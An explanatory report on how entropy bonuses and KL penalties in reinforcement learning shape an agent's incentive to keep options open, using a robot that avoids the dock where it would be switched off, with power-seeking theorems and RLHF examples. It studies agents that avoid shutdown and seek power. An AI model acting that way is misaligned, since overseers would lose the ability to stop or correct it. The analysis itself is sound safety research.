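# Entropy Bonuses, KL Penalties and the Incentive to Keep Options Open

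## The two regularizers and what is meant by seeking options

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Engineers often add a second term, a regularizer, to what the agent maximizes in order to shape how it pursues the reward. Two regularizers are widely used. An entropy bonus is extra reward for acting unpredictably. A KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty reduces the reward when the agent departs from a reference policy, a fixed way of behaving that the engineers picked beforehand. When companies train chatbots, the reference policy is usually a model of what people write.

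Entropy bonuses and KL penalties are aids to training, but they also bear on a long-standing worry in AI safety that a capable agent will try to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its options open, because doing so helps with nearly any goal. An entropy bonus can strengthen that tendency, since an agent with many courses of action open can collect more of the bonus. A KL penalty does not reward open options in this way. When the reference policy imitates people, though, it is disputed whether the penalty weakens the tendency or only makes the agent act on it in more human ways.

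### A robot with an off switch

Suppose a delivery robot starts each morning in a corridor that leads left to a dock and right to a workshop full of parcels. A technician at the dock switches off any robot that drives in. The corridor, the workshop and "off" are states. Turning left and turning right are actions, and a robot that is off has only one action, remaining off. The robot's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so "right 90%, left 10%" is a policy for the corridor. Each delivered parcel earns a reward of 1. One working day is an episode, and the complete sequence of states and actions in a day is a path.

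Most formulations also discount a reward by a factor γ for every step the agent must wait for it. With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered three steps from now is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out that discounting is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends at each step. A discount of 0.9 therefore has the same effect as a one-in-ten risk of shutdown per step.

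If a robot maximizes only reward and can see everything relevant about its situation, at least one of its best policies is deterministic. For example, if turning right is better, the robot turns right every time. Adding either regularizer changes this.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

The sum runs over the actions, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A robot that flips a coin in the corridor has entropy ln 2 = 0.693, the maximum for two actions. A robot that splits its choices 90/10 has entropy 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, and one that always turns right has entropy zero.

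KL divergence compares the policy with a reference policy π0:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π0(a) )

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference comes from the logs of human operators, who steered right nine times in ten. A coin-flipping robot then has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats from the operators. The table gives the same quantities for five policies.

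| Robot's policy (right/left) | Entropy | KL from a coin flip | KL from the operators (90/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 10/90 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 1.758 |
| 0/100 | 0 | 0.693 | 2.303 |

Entropy doesn't depend on which action gets which probability. A robot that nearly always drives to the workshop and one that nearly always drives to the dock both have an entropy of 0.325, but the KL divergence from the operators is 0 for the first and 1.758 for the second.

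The last column is also asymmetric, with a divergence of 0.105 nats for giving up left turns altogether, though the operators sometimes made them, and 2.303 nats for giving up right turns. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the divergence is large where the new policy puts substantial probability on something the reference finds unlikely. If the operators had never turned left, any probability of a left turn would make it infinite. An agent therefore incurs a small penalty for dropping a rare human habit, but a large one for taking up a habit that people hardly ever show.

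In every row, the first two columns of figures add up to ln 2. This is an instance of a general identity. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) states that, with a uniform reference, KL regularization is entropy regularization up to an additive constant. However, the constant depends on how many actions are available in a state, and a robot has two in the corridor and one when it is off.

### The two objectives side by side

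Over a whole episode, the agent with an entropy bonus maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α·H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

and the agent with a KL penalty maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − β·KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π0(·|sₜ)) ]

where t counts steps and the weights α and β say how much the regularizer matters next to the reward r. The first formula is the standard one in Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field. As α shrinks towards zero, the agent goes back to maximizing plain reward. For the second, papers on language models often leave out the discount and write simply expected reward minus β·KL(π‖π0).

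The difference shows in a single choice in the corridor, where a right turn earns 1, a left turn earns 0, and α = β = 1. With the entropy bonus, always turning right scores 1, the 90/10 policy scores 0.9 + 0.325 = 1.225, and the coin flip scores 1.193. With the KL penalty toward the operators, the same three policies score 0.895, 0.900 and −0.011. A little randomness beats none under both objectives, but the entropy bonus rewards randomness itself, whereas the KL penalty favors the 90/10 policy only because it matches the operators' behavior.

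If the operators had instead turned left nine times in ten, the entropy scores would stay the same. Under the KL penalty, however, always turning right would score −1.303, and copying the operators would score 0.1. The robot would then do better to drive to the dock most mornings, even though the reward is unchanged.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on how KL penalties fail, defines the divergence over the states that the agent's own policy reaches, and the entropy bonus likewise accrues only in states the agent visits. An agent that plans over more than one step can therefore improve its score by choosing which states to visit as well as how to act in them. The entropy bonus affects whether a robot avoids its off switch because a robot that is off has only one action left, so its entropy stays at zero. With no task reward, the bonus ends up measuring how many paths are still open.

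### Why engineers add them

Researchers usually justify the entropy bonus by saying that it keeps an agent exploring instead of settling on the first thing that works, and that it makes training smoother and more stable. Eysenbach and Levine doubt that this is the whole explanation, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce random policies, and many papers train with the bonus and then evaluate a deterministic version of the result. They argue that an entropy bonus gives the right answer to a different problem, in which the agent is unsure what the reward is or an adversary chooses it, and mixing actions makes the policy harder to exploit.

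The KL penalty is meant to keep the agent near behaviour that engineers already trust. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chatbots. In a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token, a word or part of one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text. They first trained GPT-3 further on answers written by hired contractors. Then they had contractors rank between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained the first model to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty at each token for moving away from the version that imitated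 the contractors. This report calls that version a human-imitation reference, meaning a policy trained to predict what people do or write.

The KL penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a series of models under progressively weaker penalties. Light optimization improved the summaries according to human judges, but further optimization made them worse, until higher reward model scores went with lower human ratings. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the same reason for its KL term and adds that the term "plays the role of an entropy bonus", which is one reason people conflate the two regularizers.

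According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still use the KL penalty as of 2026. But *Magistral* (2025), which describes a model trained on mathematics and code, found that the penalty was mainly a hindrance and that the entropy bonus was unstable.

### Three things that "seeking options" can mean

Suppose the robot turns away from the dock. Saying that it "seeks options" could mean that it values open options in themselves, or that it wants to deliver parcels, which it cannot do while off. It could also mean only that a robot could accomplish many different things from the workshop, whatever this one wants. Arguments about regularizers go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

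An agent with no task at all is the purest case of intrinsic option-seeking, which means valuing options for themselves. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that animals and artificial agents act to keep as wide a range of future paths open as possible. On this theory, food and survival matter because a starved agent has no paths left. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as reversing the traditional view that curiosity serves reward, since here reward serves continued exploration.

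In the traditional picture, option-seeking is instrumental: the agent keeps options open because they help it achieve some other goal. A robot of this kind has no reason to avoid the dock once it has delivered the last parcel.

Option-seeking and reward-seeking agents can look identical for long stretches. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built a simulated world of four rooms with a food source in each, and gave their agents an energy store that ran down with every step. Their option-seeking agent received no reward for eating, yet when its energy was low it went straight to the food with hardly any randomness. Once fed, it roamed all four rooms, whereas an agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source.

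An agent trained on a task with an entropy bonus has both an intrinsic and an instrumental motive to keep its options open. Setting α to zero removes the bonus and the intrinsic motive, but the instrumental motive remains, so the agent may still have a reason to resist shutdown.

Power is a property of the agent's situation, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave it a formal definition. They take the power of a state to be the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there if it acted optimally:

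POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function that assigns a number to every state, and V(s) is the highest discounted total reward obtainable from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off gets the reward of the off state, which averages 1/2. A robot that can settle in either of two workshop bays gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With ten bays, the average is 10/11. If the robot can stay in the second of two bays for only one step at a time before returning to the first, its power at γ = 0.9 is about 0.59, compared with 1/2 for the robot that is off.

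Power in this sense measures how well an agent can achieve a wide range of goals, not how many paths it has. Suppose ten buttons all open the same workshop door. A robot with an entropy bonus can earn up to ln 10 = 2.30 nats by pressing one at random, but the extra buttons don't increase its power because they make no goal easier to reach. Option-seeking means preferring states from which more futures are reachable, whatever the task, and power-seeking means preferring states from which a wide range of goals is achievable. Staying switched on usually counts as both.

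Turner and colleagues then proved that seeking power is usually the best policy in environments with a certain symmetry. If turning right leads to a relabelled copy of every state that turning left leads to, plus some others, then right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as left. The reward functions being counted are those produced by taking any one reward function and shuffling its values among the states. It follows that, for agents that maximize average reward over the long run, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

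The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. It gives every shuffled reward function equal weight, which designers trying to specify a good one would not do. The paper does not establish when an agent's power-seeking takes power from others. The theorem assumes the agent maximizes reward alone, with neither regularizer in the objective, so the instrumental incentive it describes arises without an entropy bonus.

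### The question in dispute

If engineers replace an entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward human behaviour, does the agent seek less power, or seek it in another form?

Optimists expect a KL penalty toward human behaviour to make an agent seek less power, because people rarely take the drastic steps that an unrestrained optimizer might discover, and the penalty for such steps is large. Quantilizers, agents that sample from the better part of what the reference policy would do, rest on the same idea. The opposing view is that people pursue money, allies and influence all the time, so an agent held close to human behaviour can seek power in many ways that incur little penalty. Others think the outcome depends on how far the penalty lets an agent stray over a whole episode, and on how well the reference captures the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) summarizes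 the effective rule under a penalty toward a learned imitator as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do".

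## Why an entropy bonus pays an agent to keep futures open

An agent's incentive to seek states with many choices is easiest to see when the task reward is zero, because the agent then maximizes only the entropy bonus.

### From one choice to a count of paths

The value of a state, written V(s), is the most an agent can expect to earn from that state onwards. With no task reward, it consists of the bonus for the present choice plus the discounted value of wherever that choice leads. Suppose each action a leads to one known next state s′. Then

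V(s) = max over π of Σ π(a) [ −α ln π(a) + γV(s′) ]

The first term in the bracket is the entropy bonus, broken down by action. To find the best policy, give each action the weight exp(γV(s′)/α), let Z be the sum of the weights, and let p(a) be each action's share of Z. The sum over actions then works out as

α ln Z − α·KL(π‖p)

The KL term costs nothing only when π equals p, so the best policy is p itself. What remains is the soft Bellman equation:

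V(s) = α ln Σ exp( γV(s′)/α )

The ordinary Bellman equation, for an agent that maximizes reward alone, uses only the value of the best next state. The soft version sums contributions from every next state, so an extra option raises a state's value even when the agent already has a good option.

Now remove the discount (γ = 1) and end the episode after a fixed number of steps. At the end V is 0, since nothing remains to collect. One step earlier, every action has the weight exp(0) = 1, so Z is simply the number of actions. One step before that, an action's weight is the number of ways to continue after taking it, and Z adds these up. Working backwards like this to a state with N(s) paths still open gives

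V(s) = α ln N(s)

The value of a state s is α times the logarithm of N(s), its path count. The agent takes each action with probability N(s′)/N(s), where s′ is the next state. Multiplying these fractions along a path cancels everything except 1/N(s), so the agent follows every complete path from s with the same probability. With no task reward, the policy does not depend on α, so a small bonus produces the same behaviour as a large one.

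Suppose the delivery robot in the corridor can turn right into the workshop, where it has three moves at every step and all of them keep it there, or left to the dock, where it is off and has only one. With three steps left after the corridor, turning right opens 3³ = 27 paths and turning left opens 1, so the best policy turns left one morning in 28. Flipping a coin in the corridor would give more entropy at that step (0.693 nats against 0.154). But over the whole day, the coin flip averages only 2.34 nats, against ln 28 = 3.33 for the best policy, because it leaves the robot off on half its days.

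| Steps left after the corridor | Paths through the workshop | Chance of turning to the dock | Docking reward that evens the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 1.10α |
| 3 | 27 | 3.6% | 3.30α |
| 9 | 19,683 | 0.005% | 9.89α |

The last column adds back a task reward. A reward of r multiplies a path's weight by exp(r/α), so a docking reward of r = α ln N gives one docking path as much weight as N workshop paths. Without that reward, the chance that the robot docks shrinks exponentially with the time left, but the reward needed to offset this grows only linearly.

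### What discounting and chance change

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive a more general soft Bellman equation, with discounting and random transitions, and prove that it has exactly one solution. The path count is only approximately right in that setting.

Discounting makes early branches count for more than late ones. If an action leads to a single ten-way fork, its weight at γ = 0.9 is 10^0.9, or 7.9, instead of 10. Discounting also caps the incentive. If a robot can stay in the workshop forever, its value there is α ln 3/(1 − γ), or 10.99α at γ = 0.9. In the corridor, it gives the workshop a weight of 3⁹, the same as if it had nine undiscounted steps left.

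Random transitions make the agent cautious. When an action may lead to any of several states, the agent averages their values. Each value is the logarithm of a path count, so averaging the values is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the counts. An action with even odds of reaching a state with 100 paths or a state with 1 path therefore counts as 10 paths, although the ordinary average is 50.5. Branches opened by chance add nothing to an action's value by themselves unless the designers also reward transition entropy, the unpredictability of the next state once the agent has chosen its action.

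### An agent with no other aim

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' maximum occupancy principle holds that the whole purpose of behaviour is to occupy future paths. The agent maximises the discounted sum of action entropy and transition entropy, each with its own weight. To justify using entropy, they require that the agent's gain from a transition depend only on the transition's probability p, be larger for rarer transitions, vary smoothly with p and add up over successive steps. Only a multiple of −ln p meets all these conditions. The proof establishes how to measure the occupation of path space, but it doesn't show that an agent should value it.

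In this framework, death is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where its only action is "stay". It yields no further entropy, the lowest possible value, so an agent that can foresee it steers away. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* argues that this survival instinct rests on an implicit constraint in how the modeller divides the world into actions and states. The path count supports that reading. Suppose the technician cut power to the robot's motors but still let it choose at every step among three buttons that do nothing. The dock would then have 27 paths too, and the robot would turn left half the time.

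The four-room experiment was small enough for the researchers to compute the optimal policy directly. Each room measured five squares by five, and the agent had up to nine moves, including standing still. The world had 104 locations and 101 energy levels, the lowest of which meant death, for a total of 10,504 states. The researchers rewarded only action entropy, with γ = 0.99, and ran episodes of 50,000 steps.

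The researchers compared the occupancy agent with two others. The first, a random walker, starved before it had seen much of the arena. The second earned a reward for every step it stayed alive and a far smaller one for reaching food. The researchers made it act at random as often as it could while still surviving as long as the occupancy agent. That was 45% of the time. It still did not roam as the occupancy agent did, because it acted at random equally often in every situation instead of only in safe ones. The occupancy agent visited every location unless the food was very meagre.

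In another simulation from the same paper, a mouse rewarded for entropy had to lure a cat away from food. It circled an obstacle about equally often in both directions, whereas a mouse rewarded for survival went clockwise up to 90% of the time. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control that includes an entropy bonus. They set every task reward to zero and ended the episode if the robot fell over. The robot learned to keep its balance, walk and sometimes jump, so the incentive is strong enough to shape behaviour when a neural network has to estimate the values.

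An agent that keeps its own options open does not necessarily keep anyone else's open. In another simulation, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. When the agent was rewarded only for action entropy, the fence was open about half the time and the pet stayed mostly on one side. When transition entropy was rewarded equally, the agent almost always left the fence open, because the pet's position was part of the state and a free pet made the next state less predictable.

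*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared the occupancy agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which behaviour serves to reach preferred states and reduce uncertainty. Both agents lived in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food came and went, and an agent had to stand on a source to tell whether it was full. A parameter d controlled how strictly the active-inference agent followed its best plan. At d = 0.8, the two agents behaved with about the same randomness and lived about equally long, but the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for the active-inference agent.

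Raising d made the active-inference agent live longer, but it settled beside one source. An occupancy agent also avoids death, because death closes off paths, but it will accept some risk in return for variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had seen the same behavior in an occupancy agent balancing a pole on a cart, which let the pole swing widely instead of holding it upright.

### When the bonus outweighs the task

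An entropy bonus can conflict with the agent's task over when an episode should end. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) gives a minimal example. An agent starts at one end of a row of five nodes and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the other end, where the episode stops. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only the top tenth of that range moves it forward.

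For continuous actions like these, entropy measures how widely the policy spreads over the range. A uniform policy on a range of width 2 has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.7. With α = 0.2, the bonus is about 0.14 per step, so an agent that moves at random receives a net reward of about 0.09 per step for as long as it stays away from the exit. Over nine training runs, SAC with a fixed α made almost no progress, while its estimate of future reward kept rising. When the algorithm could adjust α during training, the agent learned to finish every time, but only after the bonus had shrunk.

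Yu and colleagues call this reward inflation, because the bonus raises the reward of every step, but only until the episode ends. They found a less artificial case in a standard test where a two-legged robot earns up to 300 points for walking to a distant goal and loses 100 if it falls. About a million steps into training, the robot began doing the splits, a position in which it neither fell nor advanced and could keep collecting the entropy bonus until the time limit. The bonus had largely faded by 1.2 million steps, but the robot still had the habit at 2 million.

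An entropy bonus can also lower the value of continuing. The entropy of a continuous policy is negative when the policy is concentrated on a narrow enough range. The bonus then becomes a penalty on every further step, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode early.

### Entropy in the value and entropy in the update

SAC uses entropy in both the policy update and the value estimate. The policy update adjusts the action probabilities in a state to favour valuable actions while keeping some randomness. The value estimate adds the entropy the agent will collect in later states to an action's current value. Yu and colleagues separated the two uses with a variant called SACLite, which keeps entropy in the policy update but drops it from the value estimate.

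In the corridor, this removes the preference. With no task reward, SACLite assigns the dock and the workshop a value of zero, so the update favours choosing each with equal probability, however many steps remain. An entropy bonus gives an agent a reason to seek out states with many options only if it is included in the value of earlier choices.

So two algorithms that both have an "entropy bonus" may create different incentives. Several well-known algorithms use entropy only in the update, including A3C and PPO, which OpenAI used for its early RLHF models. The objective in the first section, which sums discounted entropy over the whole episode, describes SAC but not these algorithms.

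The second remedy, SACZero, keeps entropy in the value but subtracts its running average, so an average step adds no bonus. This removes most of the reward for merely prolonging an episode. Differences between states remain, however, so the agent still receives a positive bonus in a room with more choices than average.

Both variants solved the five-node chain with a fixed α. On a broader set of tasks, including robot arms, driving and walking, SACLite generally matched or beat SAC. When the researchers added an obstacle to a navigation task after training, SACLite scored 9.68 and SAC scored 9.46. The usual benefits of the bonus seem to come mainly from the update, so engineers can get them without rewarding the agent for its future options.

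Reward inflation should not matter in tasks that never end, because adding the same amount to every step's reward does not change any decision. In an endless version of the chain, SAC, SACLite and SACZero performed alike. But SAC still did much worse than SACLite at pushing and lifting objects with a robot arm, although those tasks have no terminal state either. Yu and colleagues suggest that the bonus made values harder to learn because its size kept shifting, and that it drew the policy towards behaviour unrelated to the task.

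### What the bonus counts as an option

The path count treats two actions as different even if they do the same thing. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) tested the effect of this in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that started in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the top left. The agent could move up, down, left or right, but had many copies of the "right" action. As the researchers added more copies, SAC stopped reaching the goal and stayed near the start, because spreading probability evenly over the actions pushed the agent back to the right.

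Duplicate actions can even override an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown. If the robot's corridor had 27 buttons that all sent it to the dock, there would be as many paths to the dock as to the workshop, and the robot would drive to the technician on about half of mornings. An entropy bonus preserves an agent's freedom of action only to the extent that the list of actions reflects what the agent can bring about.

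Baram and colleagues propose counting distinct next states instead of distinct actions. Their algorithm learns to guess which actions could have produced an observed transition, and counts actions it cannot tell apart as one. The modified agent reached the goal. In simulated robots, correcting the distortion helped greatly when reward was rare and the agent had little other guidance, but made little difference when the task gave frequent feedback.

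Counting next states creates the opposite problem if it includes outcomes that depend on luck. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, constructed a small example. An agent makes one choice and then stays where it lands for ever. READ takes it to one of two states, depending on a hidden fact about the world, and so reveals that fact. NOISE takes it to one of two other states at random and reveals nothing. With equal weights on action entropy and transition entropy, choosing READ with probability p earns

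H(p) + (1 − p) ln 2

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice. The maximum is at p = 1/3. In any given world READ has one possible outcome and NOISE has two, and the agent spreads itself evenly over all three. It passes up the informative action two times in three, whatever the discount.

The example is deliberately extreme, because nothing the agent does afterwards can matter. When later actions do matter, planning ahead partly corrects the error. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made every action in one of their four rooms have a random result. Giving transition entropy more weight drew the agent into that room, but a longer planning horizon kept it away, because it could not reliably reach food from inside. Baram and colleagues avoid the problem by not counting the environment's own randomness.

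### Narrow routes

When a task has only one good path, an agent rewarded for entropy may avoid it. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a two-step example. At the first step, half the range of actions leads to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, actions in one tenth of the range give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

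A reward-maximizer goes to the good state and aims carefully. With α = 1, the soft value of the good state is about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61, because the agent has to keep its actions within a range of width 0.2. The soft value of the bad state is higher, at about −1 + ln 2 = −0.31, because the agent's actions there make no difference and it can act completely at random. SAC learned to head for the bad state, while PPO learned the correct route. More training would not have helped SAC, because its policy was already close to optimal for its objective.

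The bad state is also a dead end in practice. The entropy bonus makes an agent avoid dead ends that leave it no choices, but it can attract the agent to a dead end that leaves it many choices, none of which matter.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a designer can insert traps of this kind into any environment with continuous actions. The traps leave the reward-maximizing policy unchanged but make the entropy-maximizing agent follow any policy the designer chooses, including the worst one. This means no general guarantee is possible, but it doesn't show that such traps are common. To find evidence on how common they are, the researchers simulated a fast wheeled vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot, and SAC did worse than PPO on all three. SAC learned to fly the quadrotor well with a simplified model of it but failed with a realistic one.

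SAC and PPO differ in more than their treatment of entropy, so comparing them is not enough to identify the cause. In a test that better isolates it, the researchers trained a second value estimate without entropy and switched to it whenever the two estimates disagreed strongly. The modified SAC steered the vehicle back onto its path and kept the quadrotor on course.

The same incentive helps on other tasks. SAC beat PPO at getting around a wall that blocked the direct route to a goal, and at making a one-legged robot hop. In both tasks, the bonus led the agent to try moves that looked poor at the time but made better ones available.

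### Whether a small weight makes this negligible

Defenders of the entropy bonus can reply that engineers keep α small or shrink it during training, and that the agent returns to maximizing reward as α approaches zero. In the five-node chain above, loitering is no longer worthwhile once α falls below about 0.07, and in the two-step example the good state scores higher once α is below about 0.87. Yu and colleagues found hardly any difference between SAC and SACLite on several standard walking tasks.

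How small α must be to keep the entropy bonus harmless depends on the length of the task. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 per parcel and has three choices per step. With an α of 0.01, it can collect a bonus of 0.01 × ln 3 at each step. Over a thousand undiscounted steps, that adds up to 11, as much as the reward for eleven parcels. A discount factor of 0.99 would cap the total at 1.1.

Shrinking α during training also has a drawback. Yu and colleagues point out that the early bonus may already have taught the policy a behavior that it is slow to unlearn, like the walker's splits. Starting with a low α avoids this but gives up exploration, and it made even SACLite perform worse on a walking course with obstacles.

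The reply is weakest where the task reward is the same for every option. Suppose the robot has delivered its last parcel and returns to the corridor with three steps of the day left. Neither direction earns anything more, so a robot that maximizes reward alone has no reason to prefer one. A robot with an entropy bonus in its value estimate should turn right 27 times in 28, whether α is 0.001 or 1, because α cancels out of the policy. In a trained network, errors in the value estimates may hide the effect of a very small bonus, but the objective itself favors turning right for any α above zero.

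## How a KL penalty weights futures by the reference policy

An entropy bonus gives an agent a reason to keep futures open because a state with more actions offers more entropy. A KL penalty toward a uniform reference also encourages random behaviour, but it pays nothing for the number of actions. Suppose a state s has |A(s)| actions, so that a uniform reference gives each one a probability of 1/|A(s)|. Putting that probability into the definition of KL divergence gives

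H(π) = ln|A(s)| − KL(π‖uniform)

An entropy bonus of weight α equals a reward of α·ln|A(s)| at every step, which depends only on the state, minus a KL penalty of weight α for departing from the uniform reference. In a workshop where the robot has three moves, the reward is α·ln 3, or about 1.10α, per step. A robot that is off has only one action, so its reward is α·ln 1, which is zero.

*A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023) gives a version for any reference policy. A KL penalty of weight β is equivalent to an entropy bonus of weight β plus an extra reward of β·ln π0(a|s) for each action. With a uniform reference policy, the extra reward is −β·ln|A(s)|, which cancels the advantage that the entropy bonus gives to states with many actions. With a reference policy that imitates humans,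 the extra reward is −0.11β for an action people take 90% of the time and −4.61β for one they take 1% of the time.

### When the payment changes behaviour

The extra reward that the entropy bonus adds compared with the KL penalty doesn't change the best policy if every path collects the same total. In an episode of exactly ten steps with three actions in every state, that total is 10.99α whatever the agent does, so the entropy bonus and the KL penalty lead to the same policy. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) rely on this equivalence in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they treat the entropy bonus as a pull toward a shared uniform policy and use it to make separately trained robot controllers behave alike.

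The α·ln|A(s)| term matters once the agent can influence its total over an episode. If the agent can end an episode early, each further step adds another α·ln|A(s)|, so the term rewards the agent for continuing. If some states have more actions than others, the term favors the states with more actions. A room with nine moves adds 1.10α more per step than a room with three, even if the extra moves are useless.

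In the five-node chain that Yu and colleagues built, this per-step reward was 0.2 × ln 2, because the width of the range takes the place of |A(s)| for continuous actions. This is the same 0.14 that outweighed the step penalty of 0.05 and kept their agent loitering. If a KL penalty toward the uniform reference replaces the bonus, with the same weight and no discount, every step reduces the return by at least 0.05 and finishing becomes worthwhile. The best policy then moves forward 30% of the time at the first node and 82%, 93% and 94% of the time at the next three. It finishes in about 8 steps on average, whereas an agent acting uniformly at random would need about 9,200.

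Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues draw the same contrast for agents with no task reward. In their equation for the value of a state, every available action has a coefficient of 1, so the coefficients sum to the number of actions. Replacing entropy with a KL penalty changes each coefficient to the action's probability under the reference. These probabilities sum to 1 however many actions are available, so extra actions no longer raise a state's value. In their four-room world, a KL agent with a uniform reference died quickly, because being dead had the same value for it as being alive.

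They also overstate the effect of the term −ln|A(s)| when they describe it as a penalty on states with many actions, "the opposite goal" to occupying paths. The term exactly cancels the extra entropy available in such a state, so the agent is indifferent to the number of actions rather than averse to it. They say in their own supplement that the agent prefers all states equally.

The result depends on the reference including only available actions. Suppose a designer gives the reference the same three actions in every state, including after shutdown, when the robot can only remain off. The forced action then incurs a penalty of β·ln 3 per step, and the robot avoids the dock as strongly as it would with an entropy bonus. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out this possibility but see little justification for a reference that assigns probability to impossible actions. A designer could still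 create one by accident, by removing unavailable actions from the agent's list but not from the reference's.

### The value of a state under a KL penalty

To find what a KL agent does when there is a task reward, suppose each action a earns r(s,a) and leads to one known next state s′. With no discount, the value of a state is

V(s) = max over π of Σ π(a) [ r(s,a) + V(s′) − β ln( π(a)/π0(a) ) ]

The solution follows the same steps as for the entropy bonus, with π0(a)·exp((r(s,a) + V(s′))/β) as the weight of each action. The best policy again takes each action in proportion to its weight, and

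V(s) = β ln Σ π0(a) exp( (r(s,a) + V(s′))/β )

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same recursion. Unlike the soft Bellman equation, this recursion multiplies each term in the sum by π0(a), which makes the sum a weighted average. Adding an action always increases a sum of positive terms, but it raises an average only if the new action's term is above the existing average.

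Applying the recursion repeatedly until the end of the episode multiplies the reference probabilities along each path and adds up the rewards. If R is the total reward on a path and E_π0 is the average over the paths the reference would follow from s, the result is

V(s) = β ln E_π0[ exp(R/β) ]

The best policy follows each path with probability

π*(path) = π0(path)·exp(R/β) / E_π0[ exp(R/β) ]

An agent with a KL penalty weights each path by its probability under the reference policy times exp(R/α), where R is the path's total reward, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. An agent with an entropy bonus uses exp(R/α) alone. A uniform reference divides a path's weight by the number of actions at every step, but an added reward of α·ln|A(s)| at each step multiplies it by the same number, so every path starts with equal weight.

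A shorter proof treats the whole path as a single choice. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, use the chain rule for KL divergence, by which the expected penalties at each step add up to the divergence between the two distributions over paths. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, then needs only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Any policy π scores β·KL(π‖π*) less than the maximum, so only π* reaches it. He traces the formula to control theory work from the 2000s and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

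The path formula can overvalue actions with random results. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and β = 1. Treating both outcomes as paths the agent can reweight gives a value of ln((e¹⁰ + 1)/2) = 9.31. But if the agent controls only its actions, it can't change these probabilities, so the action is worth 5. In *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory*, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) distinguish the problem in which the agent controls only its actions from the one in which it also controls the transition probabilities. The simple path formula solves the second problem, and the two coincide when transitions are deterministic. Bhole and colleagues describe the higher valuation as risk-seeking, since it assumes that the agent can make good outcomes more likely by accepting a KL penalty. In a random environment, the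 agent has to average over the possible outcomes at each step before applying the exponential.

### The reward as evidence

The optimal path distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) develop this interpretation for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, or the belief before seeing the evidence. The factor exp(R/β) is the strength of the evidence for each path, and the optimal policy is the posterior, or the revised belief.

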